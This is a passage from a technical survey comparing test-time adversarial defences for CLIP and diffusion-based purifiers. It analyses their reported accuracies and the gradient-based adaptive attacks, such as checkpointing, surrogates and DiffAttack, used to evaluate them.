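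R-TPT keeps the part of the objective that measures the uncertainty of each copy's own prediction and drops the part that measures disagreement between copies. Under attack, making the copies agree could pull those that escaped the perturbation towards the wrong label predicted by the others. R-TPT then averages the predictions, giving more weight to the copies it scores as more reliable.

### Correcting the embedding directly

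Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, leave both the image and the prompt alone. ATAC makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way. These changes weaken a perturbation computed for the original alignment, so the embeddings of the copies should drift back towards the right class. ATAC averages the drifts and moves the embedding seven times as far in that direction:

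$$\bar d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(f(x_i) - f(x)\big), \qquad f^* = f(x) + 7\,\bar d$$

Su and Balogh print the difference with the opposite sign, which would push the embedding away from the copies, contradicting their explanation. ATAC applies the correction only if the average cosine between the five drifts and their mean exceeds 0.85, because the drifts of clean images tend to point in different directions. Its accuracy was nearly the same for every multiplier of three or more, so the direction of the drift matters much more than its length.

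ReACT-CLIP uses noisy copies instead of rotated ones and adjusts the correction to each image. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, measure how far the embedding moves under weak noise ($d_{low}$) and under stronger noise ($d_{high}$), and compute

$$r = \frac{d_{high} - d_{low}}{d_{low}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r$$

Stronger attacks generally give a larger $r$. A second quantity, $J$, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the defence slightly distorts the image. If $r + J$ is below 0.7, ReACT-CLIP leaves the embedding unchanged. Otherwise, it averages the embeddings of ten copies of the image with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then moves the original embedding to that average and as far again beyond it. Malik and colleagues fitted the formula for $\sigma$ to PGD attacks on the Caltech256 dataset and used it unchanged on all the others.

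### Lowering the energy or planting a backdoor

Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, go back to changing the image. Their method, ET3, lowers a quantity called energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} \exp(s_k(x)), \qquad -\nabla E(x) = \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k(x)$$

where $s_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the corresponding probability. A step that lowers the energy pushes up every score in proportion to its current probability, so it usually favours the class already in the lead, much as the anti-adversary does. Mirza and colleagues argue that the true class can still win. The attacker could push its score down because that score responds strongly to the image, so ET3 should be able to push it up again just as easily.

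For CLIP, the sum can run over the task's labels or over about 21,000 general labels. With the general labels, ET3 lowered one encoder's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.67% to 66.23%. Mirza and colleagues noticed that the encoder often matched images of cats and dogs with labels such as "pet food", and that ET3 then reinforced these matches.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, detect attacks by altering CLIP itself. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a network that links a chosen trigger to a chosen response, and normally an attacker plants it. Wang and colleagues' defence, BaP, plants one whose trigger is the attack. They ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded the average change in the signals inside the encoder's sixth layer. From this change they kept only directions in which clean images produce little activity, which gave the trigger direction $t$. The response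 direction $y$ comes from an arbitrary phrase, "a white teapot", again restricted to directions that clean images hardly use. The edit to the layer's weights $W$ is a single formula:

$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^\top}{\|t\|^2}$$

For an incoming signal $h$, the layer now adds $y$ multiplied by $(t \cdot h)/\|t\|^2$, which is near zero unless $h$ has a component along the trigger. If the response exceeds a threshold, BaP changes the image by up to 4/255, taking two steps away from its current embedding and one towards typical clean signals. The first two steps are essentially TTC, and including them raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 22.3% to 52.3%. An image that stays below the threshold takes 3.75 milliseconds, barely longer than with plain CLIP, while R-TPT takes 176 milliseconds for every image.

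### The reported accuracies

*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does at inference. Nearly all published results for these defences assume this attacker, which is plausible because CLIP's weights are public. Every robust figure in the table comes from such an attack. In the encoder names, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the encoder divides an image into.

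| Defence and tester | Encoder | Attack and budget | ImageNet, clean / robust | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Xing and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 59.7 / 1.2 | 85.1 / 0.7 | 57.1 / 0.3 |
| TTC (Xing and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 49.4 / 38.4 | 81.2 / 28.8 | 56.3 / 14.3 |
| TTC (Xing and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 34.0 / 12.7 | 81.2 / 28.5 | 56.3 / 9.1 |
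| R-TPT (Su and Balogh) | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | not given | 82.2 / 33.8 | 52.7 / 18.5 |
| ATAC (Su and Balogh) | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | not given | 79.4 / 91.8 | 52.7 / 86.3 |
| None (Wang and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 63.9 / 0.0 | 88.1 / 0.5 | 59.6 / 0.1 |
| TTC (Wang and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 40.9 / 27.8 | 90.0 / 28.2 | 63.1 / 11.1 |
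| R-TPT (Wang and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 66.7 / 51.0 | 81.6 / 69.2 | 51.8 / 36.4 |
| ET3 (Wang and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 58.6 / 10.2 | 77.7 / 29.2 | 50.0 / 13.9 |
| BaP (Wang and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 60.3 / 39.6 | 86.8 / 59.1 | 57.5 / 34.1 |
| None (Mirza and colleagues) | ViT-L/14, TeCoA | two AutoAttack attacks, 4/255 | 74.9 / 44.5 | 79.6 / 37.1 | 50.3 / 21.5 |
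| ET3 (Mirza and colleagues) | ViT-L/14, TeCoA | two AutoAttack attacks, 4/255 | 75.2 / 53.0 | 81.3 / 56.4 | 50.0 / 34.5 |

ReACT-CLIP is missing because Malik and colleagues mainly report averages across datasets. With ViT-B/32, it averaged 65.38% accuracy on clean images and 61.04% under ten-step PGD at 4/255 across twelve datasets, including both CIFAR sets. Across ImageNet and four of its variants, it averaged 45.78% on clean images and 42.97% under the same attack.

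ET3 raises robust accuracy on ImageNet from 44.5% to 53.0% for an encoder that was already partly robust, and from 0% to 10.2% for ordinary CLIP. The gains of 8.5 and 10.2 points are close, but the test on ordinary CLIP used only a quarter of the attack budget.

The settings of the defence can matter as much as the encoder. Xing and colleagues gave TTC two steps against the 1/255 attack and five against the 4/255 attack. Using five steps lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 34.0%, slightly below that of the TeCoA encoder, although TTC was meant to avoid TeCoA's loss of accuracy. A real defender doesn't know the attack's budget and would have to pick one setting for both. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, TTC has the same clean accuracy as adding random noise, so its threshold evidently separated out the clean images there.

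The attacks that these papers call AutoAttack also differ. Mirza and colleagues run two of AutoAttack's four attacks for 100 iterations, while Wang and colleagues run only a targeted version of one for 50. Mirza and colleagues also keep CIFAR images at their native size, which gives the attack 3,072 values to perturb. Enlarging the images to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack would give it 49 times as many. Even with the same attack and budget, the anti-adversary scored 12.4% on CIFAR-10 in Xing and colleagues' tests and 63.5% in Wang and colleagues', a larger difference than a change from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 would be expected to explain.

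### When the attack gives away the label

ATAC's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 86.27%, but CLIP correctly labels only 57.14% of the unmodified images. CLIP must therefore mislabel at least 29% of the test images when they are unmodified, but label them correctly after they have been attacked and then defended with ATAC.

Su and Balogh traced this to the attack. Ordinary PGD maximises the loss for the true label, so it pushes the embedding away from the true class. ATAC estimates the opposite direction, which points back to the true class, and so recovers the label from the attack rather than from the picture. They tested this explanation by changing the attack, without adapting it to ATAC. ATAC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 44.52% when PGD stopped as soon as CLIP made an error. It fell to 21.52% when the attack moved the embedding as far as possible without using the label, and to 18.02%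 when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label. The 86.27% therefore doesn't hold even against an attacker who doesn't know about ATAC.

They also raised the budget to 127.5/255, half the colour range, and ATAC's accuracy rose to 95.05%. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. A deterministic classifier would give them all the same label, which would be right for about 1% of CIFAR-100. The 94-point gap shows how badly PGD searches against this defence. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes a defence based on the same consistent drift and reports robust accuracy above clean accuracy. It presents this as a discovery about adversarial perturbations, but the result is better evidence about the attack that produced them.

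Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, which prevents the most obvious form of this effect. But ReACT-CLIP's average robust accuracy is 58.47% at 1/255, 61.04% at 4/255 and 59.83% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at the larger budgets. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at 1/255 to weak attacks that the defence fails to detect, but an attacker with a larger budget could use those attacks too.

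BaP's accuracy was higher than TTC's and varied less across seven attacks made without knowledge of the defence. Three of the attacks aimed for a chosen wrong label, and two used no labels. On ImageNet at 4/255, BaP's accuracy stayed between 34.6% and 42.4%, while TTC's ranged from 0.3% to 25.4%.

### Attacks built for each defence

Su and Balogh then designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC. The first, Lure, makes the five drifts point the same way, which triggers the correction, and chooses the perturbation so that the corrected embedding gets the wrong label. It averages gradients over the augmented copies. The second, Avoid, aims to fool plain CLIP while keeping the drifts scattered so that ATAC doesn't correct the embedding.

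They ran a matching pair of attacks against TTC. The Lure attack, which Xing and colleagues had proposed themselves, looks for images whose embedding the counterattack can hardly move. The Avoid attack increases both the classification loss and the distance the counterattack moves the embedding. All the attacks had a budget of 4/255.

| Dataset | ATAC, ordinary PGD | ATAC, Lure | ATAC, Avoid | TTC, ordinary PGD | TTC, Lure | TTC, Avoid |
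|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27% | 5.83% | 11.25% | 9.06% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
| Caltech256 | 90.86% | 15.83% | 47.50% | 27.25% | 4.58% | 8.75% |
| OxfordPets | 87.46% | 10.83% | 45.83% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 1.67% |
| StanfordCars | 70.80% | 4.17% | 18.33% | 12.84% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 66.57% | 6.25% | 9.17% | 13.57% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
| DTD (textures) | 76.06% | 3.33% | 15.42% | 11.40% | 0.42% | 0.83% |

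The adaptive figures are all multiples of 1/240, so they probably come from about 240 images per dataset and could be off by a few points. Su and Balogh call the remaining accuracy "nontrivial robustness", but it is only an upper bound on robustness. They count the attack's running time, 0.65 seconds per image, as a further advantage. They attribute Avoid's weaker results to a conflict between its two aims, because pushing the embedding away from the true label makes the drifts line up. Aiming for a wrong label would reduce that conflict.

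The later comparisons don't include a comparable test of R-TPT. Su and Balogh, Mirza and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all computed their perturbations on CLIP without the prompt tuning. An attacker could average gradients over R-TPT's random copies of the image, as EOT does, and at first ignore the small change that tuning makes to the prompt.

ReACT-CLIP's main results also come only from attacks on undefended CLIP. An attack on the defence itself would need EOT to handle its noise and BPDA to handle its on-off decision. An attacker could also look for an image that CLIP misclassifies while $r + J$ stays below 0.7, because the defence does nothing below that threshold.

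Wang and colleagues attacked BaP's detector by running ten steps of PGD on the edited model at 1/255, with a penalty whenever the backdoor's response exceeded the threshold. BaP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2% at the most effective of the three penalty weights they tried. With a heavier penalty, accuracy was 34.7%, because the attack put too much weight on evading the detector. An attacker can try every weight on each image and keep whichever works, which would reduce accuracy to 27.2% or lower. The attack also left out the correction that BaP applies after detection, so it was not optimized to find perturbations that survive that correction.

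ET3 had the most careful test, but the test used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 rather than CLIP's classifications. Mirza and colleagues counted an ImageNet image as robust only if it was classified correctly under both a BPDA attack on the defended network and perturbations transferred from the undefended one. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 37.70%, compared with 34.96% for the network alone under AutoAttack. ET3's gain was almost eleven points when the attacker was unaware of the defence. BPDA uses an approximate gradient, but ET3 is meant to run for only a few steps, so computing the exact gradient may be feasible and might remove more of the gain.

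They also tested ET3 on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP's image encoder. With the ordinary encoder, the average score under attack over four captioning and question-answering tasks was 0.9 without ET3 and 16.7 with it, but fell to 4.5 when the attack took ET3 into account. With a TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255, the average was 19.7 without ET3, 30.9 with it, and 28.6 when the attack took ET3 into account. Against an attack of this last kind, ET3 seems to help very little unless the encoder is already robust.

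### What the "provable" defence proves

Mirza and colleagues' theorem concerns a classifier with two classes. It assumes that both scores are linear within the distance $\varepsilon_d$ that ET3 may move the image. Let $p_y$ and $p_w$ be the probabilities of the true and the wrong class, $g_y$ and $g_w$ the gradients of their scores, and $r = s_y - s_w$ the true class's lead, which is negative if the attack has succeeded. If $\varepsilon_d > -2r/\|g_y\|$ and

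$$p_y\|g_y\| > C\,p_w\|g_w\|, \qquad C > \max\left\{\frac{e^{|r|}\,\varepsilon_d\|g_y\|}{\varepsilon_d\|g_y\| + 2r},\; 1\right\}$$

then one ET3 step of the right size produces the correct label.

Suppose an attacked image gets a probability of 90% for the wrong class and 10% for the true one. Then $e^{|r|}$ is 9, so $C$ must be greater than 9, and $p_w$ is nine times $p_y$. The true class's gradient must therefore be more than 81 times as long as the wrong class's. ET3 can succeed with a smaller ratio, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

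ET3 has no access to the true label, and the proof doesn't depend on which class is the true one. If the two labels are swapped, the same proof shows that ET3 produces the wrong label whenever the wrong class's gradient dominates by the same margin. The theorem gives a condition under which the correction works. A certified radius would also require proof that every image within the attacker's budget meets that condition, which the theorem doesn't provide. An attacker who knows about ET3 will look for images that fail the condition.

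Mirza and colleagues offer two reasons to expect the condition to hold. First, they plotted the ratio for 1,000 ImageNet images and their attacked versions on a robust classifier. ET3 corrected most of those for which $p_y\|g_y\|$ was larger, but the attack didn't take ET3 into account. Second, they describe a two-layer network, for data in well-separated clusters, in which the wrong class's gradient is almost always zero. Earlier work had already proved that this network is robust to large perturbations without ET3.

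## Computing the attacker's gradient through the whole defence

Many of the disputed results so far came from attacks whose gradient left out the purifier or only approximated it. The attacker needs to know how each colour value of the incoming image affects the classifier's loss after purification. If $P$ is the purifier, with its random numbers held fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(P(x)),\, y\big) = J_P(x)^\top \,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),\, y\big)\Big|_{z=P(x)}$$

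The gradient on the right shows which changes to the purified image would raise the loss. The Jacobian $J_P$ records how each purified value changes with each incoming value, so it converts those changes into changes to the incoming image, which the attacker can make.

BPDA with the identity leaves the purifier's Jacobian, $J_P$, out of the gradient. Suppose one unit of pattern A in the purified image raises the loss by 10 and one unit of pattern B raises it by 3, but the purifier lets through only 5% of A and 60% of B. A unit of A in the incoming image then raises the loss by 0.5, and a unit of B raises it by 1.8. BPDA would still give more weight to A, most of which the purifier removes.

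For a simple filter, leaving out $J_P$ does little harm. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers' responses to clean images and finds that blurs and JPEG stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. For ADP, however, differentiating through the whole defence instead of using BPDA halved the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Lee and Kim's tests, and had a similar effect in Croce and colleagues' earlier tests.

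### Why dozens of steps exhaust memory

Backpropagation computes this gradient by working backwards from the loss one layer at a time. Each step uses the layer's values from the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation keeps the values for every layer in memory. DiffPure runs a network with dozens of layers 100 times in a row, so ordinary backpropagation would have to store values for thousands of layers.

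Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, measured the memory needed to compute the gradient for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Five denoising steps took 14.5 gigabytes, 20 took 38.8, and 30 did not fit on a 49-gigabyte graphics card. At that rate, DiffPure's 100 steps would take roughly 170 gigabytes. Larger images need more memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports up to 25 gigabytes for five steps at 256 by 256 pixels.

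### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem in their original evaluation of DiffPure by treating denoising as a continuous path, governed by a differential equation. For a deterministic path $dx/dt = h(x,t)$, the gradient $a(t)$ of the loss with respect to $x(t)$ follows an equation of its own:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a$$

A numerical solver can therefore start at the purified image and run both equations back to the noisy one without having stored the images in between, so memory use stays constant however many steps there are. But the solver takes steps of finite size, so the path it reconstructs drifts away from the one the image took, and the resulting gradient is for a slightly different purification.

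Lee and Kim's cleanest test of this used a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Changing only how the gradient was computed, from the adjoint method to backpropagation, lowered robust accuracy from 70.47% to 35.96%. Nie and colleagues' own deterministic test had given 39.86%, so the adjoint method's error may depend heavily on the solver's settings.

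These results also weaken the evidence that randomness makes the defence more robust. Nie and colleagues had found the random version 31 points more robust than the deterministic one. Lee and Kim, using backpropagation, found a gap of 11 points, although their deterministic version also took fewer steps.

The adjoint method had also made the differential-equation layer described in the first section look more robust than it was. Its robust accuracy was only 49.28% when Lee and Kim used backpropagation instead.

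### Attacking a shorter copy

Lee and Kim attacked the full, randomised DiffPure using what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they attacked a copy of the purifier with 20 denoising steps, the most that fitted in 40 gigabytes of memory. They then tested the resulting perturbations on the real defence, which uses 100 steps. Robust accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the same PGD attack with adjoint gradients.

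The attacker's copy of the purifier has to be reasonably faithful. The attack left 50.12% robust accuracy when the copy used ten steps, but 62.93% when it used four. The copy need not match every detail, though. Against a DDPM purifier, perturbations computed with the DDIM sampler worked almost as well as those computed with DDPM itself, leaving robust accuracy at 46.68% with DDIM and 44.77% with DDPM.

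A surrogate is harder to trust when the real defence is very long. Lee and Kim's own purifier runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, calling the denoiser 470 times per purification. The most effective of the six surrogates they tried called the denoiser seven times, and the attack using it produced the 55.82% they report. Exact gradients might lower that figure further.

Even shortened copies of the defence take a long time to attack. Lee and Kim estimate that a single experiment would take almost ten days on one A100 graphics processor, with 30 denoiser calls per purification, 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step.

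### Recomputing one step at a time

Kang and colleagues' attack, DiffAttack, saves memory without shortening the purifier. It first runs the whole purification and stores only the image after each step, which for CIFAR-10 takes about 12 kilobytes per image. It then goes back to the last step, reruns it from the stored image while recording the network's internal signals, and computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial x_{t+1}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}$$

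The attack discards those signals before moving back to the previous step, so it holds only one step's signals in memory at a time. This reduced memory use for 20 steps from 38.8 gigabytes to 2.8, and 1,000 steps used 3.9 gigabytes. Kang and colleagues measured almost no extra time at 20 steps, with 1.82 seconds per gradient compared with 1.80 for ordinary backpropagation. At 1,000 steps, a gradient took 86 seconds.

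This is a form of gradient checkpointing, an older technique for training deep networks. Unlike the adjoint method and the surrogate, it gives the exact gradient, as long as the rerun reproduces the original step.

DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, using exact gradients and two other changes. Kang and colleagues added a second loss and kept attacking images that the classifier had already got wrong. Continuing the attack matters against a random defence, because an image misclassified after one purification may be classified correctly after the next.

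Li and colleagues left out the extra loss and ran plain PGD with full checkpointing, using 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83%. Doubling the number of steps to 400 gave 46.16%, so the attack seems to have converged. The 200-step attack evaluates the denoiser 400,000 times per image, or about 205 million times for their 512 test images. An earlier checkpointed attack by Chen and colleagues had left robust accuracy at 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attributed to too few steps or draws.

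Checkpointing is now practical enough for routine use. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) bases its test procedure on it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) computes exact gradients through every denoiser call and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression.

### How far the estimates moved

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) repeated several of these evaluations in *DiffBreak*, using their own checkpointing software. Their results appear below with the earlier ones, all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For every DiffPure and GDMP figure, each final image was purified once. "Draws" are the random purifications averaged for each gradient.

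| Defence | Classifier | Gradient and tester | Attack | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA (Lee and Kim) | 100 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 81.45% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint (Nie and colleagues) | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 512 | 70.64% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint (Lee and Kim) | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate (Lee and Kim) | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 46.84% |
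| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | Segment-wise (Kang and colleagues) | DiffAttack, 100 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 46.88% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | Checkpointing (Kassis and colleagues) | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | 256 | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-70-16 | Adjoint (Nie and colleagues) | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 512 | 71.29% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-70-16 | Surrogate (Lee and Kim) | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 51.13% |
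| DiffPure | WideResNet-70-16 | Segment-wise (Kang and colleagues) | DiffAttack, 100 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 45.31% |
| DiffPure | probably WideResNet-70-16 | Checkpointing (Li and colleagues) | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 45.83% |
| GDMP | WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA (Lee and Kim) | 100 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 75.59% |
| GDMP | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate (Lee and Kim) | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 512 | 24.06% |
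| GDMP | WideResNet-28-10 | Checkpointing (Kassis and colleagues) | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | 256 | 19.53% |
| DISCO | not stated | BPDA (Lee and Kim) | 100 steps | not stated | 47.18% |
| DISCO | not stated | Backpropagation (Lee and Kim) | AutoAttack | not stated | 0.00% |

The classifier in Li and colleagues' row is an inference. The earlier results they compare themselves with are the published ones for WideResNet-70-16.

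The standard error is about 2.2 points with 512 images and 3.1 with 256, so the differences between the surrogate, DiffAttack and Kassis and colleagues' attack on WideResNet-28-10 are too small to rank them. Kassis and colleagues claim a slight lead over the surrogate, but they quote Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, which is the mean of 46.84% plus one standard deviation. Compared with the mean, their attack was about a point weaker, though it took only ten steps.

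DISCO's collapse is the least excusable because memory limits did not justify relying on BPDA. DISCO is not a diffusion model and has no long chain of denoising steps. Its collapse also casts doubt on Yeh and colleagues' opposite-path defence, which builds on DISCO.

### When the recomputation goes wrong

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step matches the first. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier implementations and found several ways in which the two runs differed.

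Checkpointing code can produce a faulty gradient if it reruns the denoiser at slightly different times from the original pass. Some purifiers use a standard solver library that converts the starting time into its own number format. If the checkpointing code counts down in ordinary floating-point numbers instead, small rounding differences build up and the times no longer match. On one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's usual settings, the faulty gradient differed from the correct one by 100% of the correct one's length. Kassis and colleagues take this to mean that the two were almost at right angles, but two gradients of equal length at right angles would differ by 141%. A difference of 100% could mean an angle of 60 degrees, and a gradient at that angle would still be of some use to an attacker.

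Noise can also differ between the two runs. This hardly matters in plain DiffPure, because each step only adds its noise, and adding a constant doesn't change a derivative. It does matter if the noise enters a calculation that depends on the image, as it can in guided purifiers. Kassis and colleagues' software records the random numbers and replays them in the second run.

The most serious omission concerns the guidance. GDMP pulls the image towards the input at every step, so the input affects the result along many paths besides the initial noisy copy. Ordinary checkpointing follows only the path through the successive images. The pull is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software drops by default. *TARO* (2026) makes the same point about purifiers that optimise the image. In another single-image test, Kassis and colleagues found that leaving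 out the guidance paths gave an error more than 10,000 times the length of the true gradient. Much of that error must be a difference in length, which PGD ignores because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components. On GDMP the corrected attack improved on the surrogate by about five points, which is within the sampling error.

Kassis and colleagues verified their software by comparing every recomputed image with the stored one. This catches wrong times and wrong noise, but it misses an omitted guidance path, which leaves the images unchanged. A more complete check would fix the noise, change the input very slightly and see whether the loss changes by the amount the gradient predicts.

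The best evidence that such faults matter comes from comparing Kassis and colleagues' results with those of Yiming Liu and colleagues, who had also used checkpointing. Both groups counted an attack as successful if any of 20 purifications of the final image led to an error. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 56.25% in Liu and colleagues' test and 30.86% with Kassis and colleagues' gradients, while GDMP's fell from 40.97% to 10.55%. But Kassis and colleagues go too far in suggesting that every earlier implementation was seriously flawed. In single-purification tests, Li and colleagues' attack was at least as effective against DiffPure as theirs. It used the DDPM sampler, whose steps are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the rounding problem should not arise.

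### MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion, by Song and colleagues, starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the input and uses the input only to guide the denoising. An attack that omits the guidance gradients therefore has no gradient path from the loss back to the image. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67% with a WideResNet-28-10, about as high as many ordinary classifiers' accuracy on clean images.

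Kassis and colleagues included the guidance paths in the gradient and attacked 256 images with AutoAttack. They used 128 purifications both to average the gradients and to score the result. Robust accuracy was 2.73% when one error among the 128 counted as a successful attack, and 25.78% when the defence returned the most common of the 128 labels.

The fall from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects both a better gradient and a stricter scoring rule. Kassis and colleagues don't report the accuracy for a single purification, which would separate the two effects, but the majority-vote result puts a rough upper limit on it. When the vote is wrong, at most half of an image's purifications can have received the correct label. The vote was right for 25.78% of images. Even if every purification of those images was classified correctly, accuracy for a single purification could be no higher than about 63%. The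 new attack therefore accounts for at least about 30 points of the fall. How the remaining 60 divide between the attack and the scoring rule is unknown.

### Whether purpose-built attacks are needed

Kang and colleagues doubted that exact gradients would be enough. In a chain of thousands of layers, they argued, the gradient may shrink to nothing or blow up before it reaches the image. DiffAttack therefore maximises

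$$L_{cls} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

where $L_{cls}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps of noising, $x'_t$ is the image at the same noise level on the way back, and $d$ is the distance between them. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha(t)$ are weights. The extra term pushes the denoiser off course at many points along the way, some of them only a few steps from the input.

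DiffPure's robust accuracy was 54.69% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 46.88% at 1 and 53.12% at 10. This suggests that the added loss helped the attack, but Kang and colleagues don't report a run without it. Li and colleagues' plain PGD attack did as well as DiffAttack, so vanishing gradients can't have been a decisive obstacle.

Kang and colleagues also offer a theorem linking the added loss to errors in the denoiser. The theorem gives an upper bound on a distance between distributions, but that distance can never exceed 1 anyway. At DiffPure's noise level and the full 8/255 budget, one term of the bound is already about 1.41, so the inequality holds whatever the denoiser does and gives no support for the loss.

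Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue against averaging the gradient over random purifications of an image. Some purifications are easier to attack than others, and the average gradient may be a poor direction for attacking any of them. Their attack selects the vulnerable purifications and concentrates on those.

Kassis and colleagues reply that neither addition is necessary, because a standard attack with exact gradients already steers the denoiser. Their theorem concerns $Q(x)$, the probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels, averaged over purifications. Its gradient can be written in two ways:

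$$\nabla_x Q = \int \Pr(\neg y \mid \hat x_0)\, \nabla_x\, p(\hat x_{t^*:0} \mid x)\; d\hat x_{t^*:0} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[\nabla_x \Pr(\neg y \mid \hat x_0)\big]$$

$\hat x_{t^*:0}$ is a whole purification path and $\hat x_0$ is the image at its end. In the integral, the classifier's output for each finished image is fixed, and the attack changes only the probability of each path. The right-hand side instead fixes the random numbers, so the attack changes the finished image. A standard attack estimates the right-hand side by averaging over random draws. In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues conclude that "the two attacks are equivalent" and that the robustness claims for diffusion purification are therefore invalid.

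The equivalence holds for smooth functions, but it doesn't support the conclusion about robustness, because the same identity applies to other smooth random purifiers, good or bad. If a purifier always recovered the clean image exactly, both sides would be zero and the attack would fail. The theorem's phrase "modifying the parameters" of the denoiser is inaccurate, since only the denoiser's input changes, not its weights. The theorem also doesn't show that a successful perturbation exists within the budget, or that gradient steps will find it. It confirms that averaging exact gradients is a sound way to raise the average error, so an attacker needs no separate theory of the purifier.

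Wang and colleagues' objection can still apply, because attacks usually maximise a loss rather than $Q$ itself. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, purifications that the classifier already mislabels produce large gradients, and those it labels correctly with confidence produce almost none. The average gradient can then give little weight to the purifications that the attacker still has to defeat.

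An experiment by Lee and Kim is better evidence that attacks exploit the denoiser. They put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier whose robust accuracy was 69.03% on its own. The purifier lowered robust accuracy to 58.24% with 100 noising steps and to 52.97% with 200. It evidently helped the attacker more than the defender, though some of the loss may come from poorer images, since the purifier used only five denoising steps.

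Kassis and colleagues also reran the purpose-built attacks with corrected gradients, on 256 images each. On CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% under both plain AutoAttack and DiffAttack, and 38.28% under DiffHammer. Against GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than plain AutoAttack, with robust accuracy of 25.39% under DiffHammer and 16.8% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with a DeiT-S classifier behind DiffPure and a vote over eight purifications, robust accuracy was 42.21% under DiffAttack and 32.81% under plain AutoAttack.

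When one error in ten purifications counts as a success, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 10.16% robust accuracy, against 17.19% for the plain attack, a difference of 18 images. This gap is more than twice the standard error, although Kassis and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind to random variation. DiffHammer's lead was 14 points in Wang and colleagues' own runs, so correcting the gradients halved it. Exact gradients account for most of the fall in DiffPure's measured robustness, but a purpose-built attack can still find perturbations that the plain one misses. An evaluator with enough compute should run both attacks with the same corrected gradients and count an image as robust only if it survives both.

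## Counting random draws and repeated attempts

With a purifier that adds fresh noise every time, an image has no fixed label, only a probability of error,

$$q(x) = \Pr_r\big[f(P_r(x)) \neq y\big]$$

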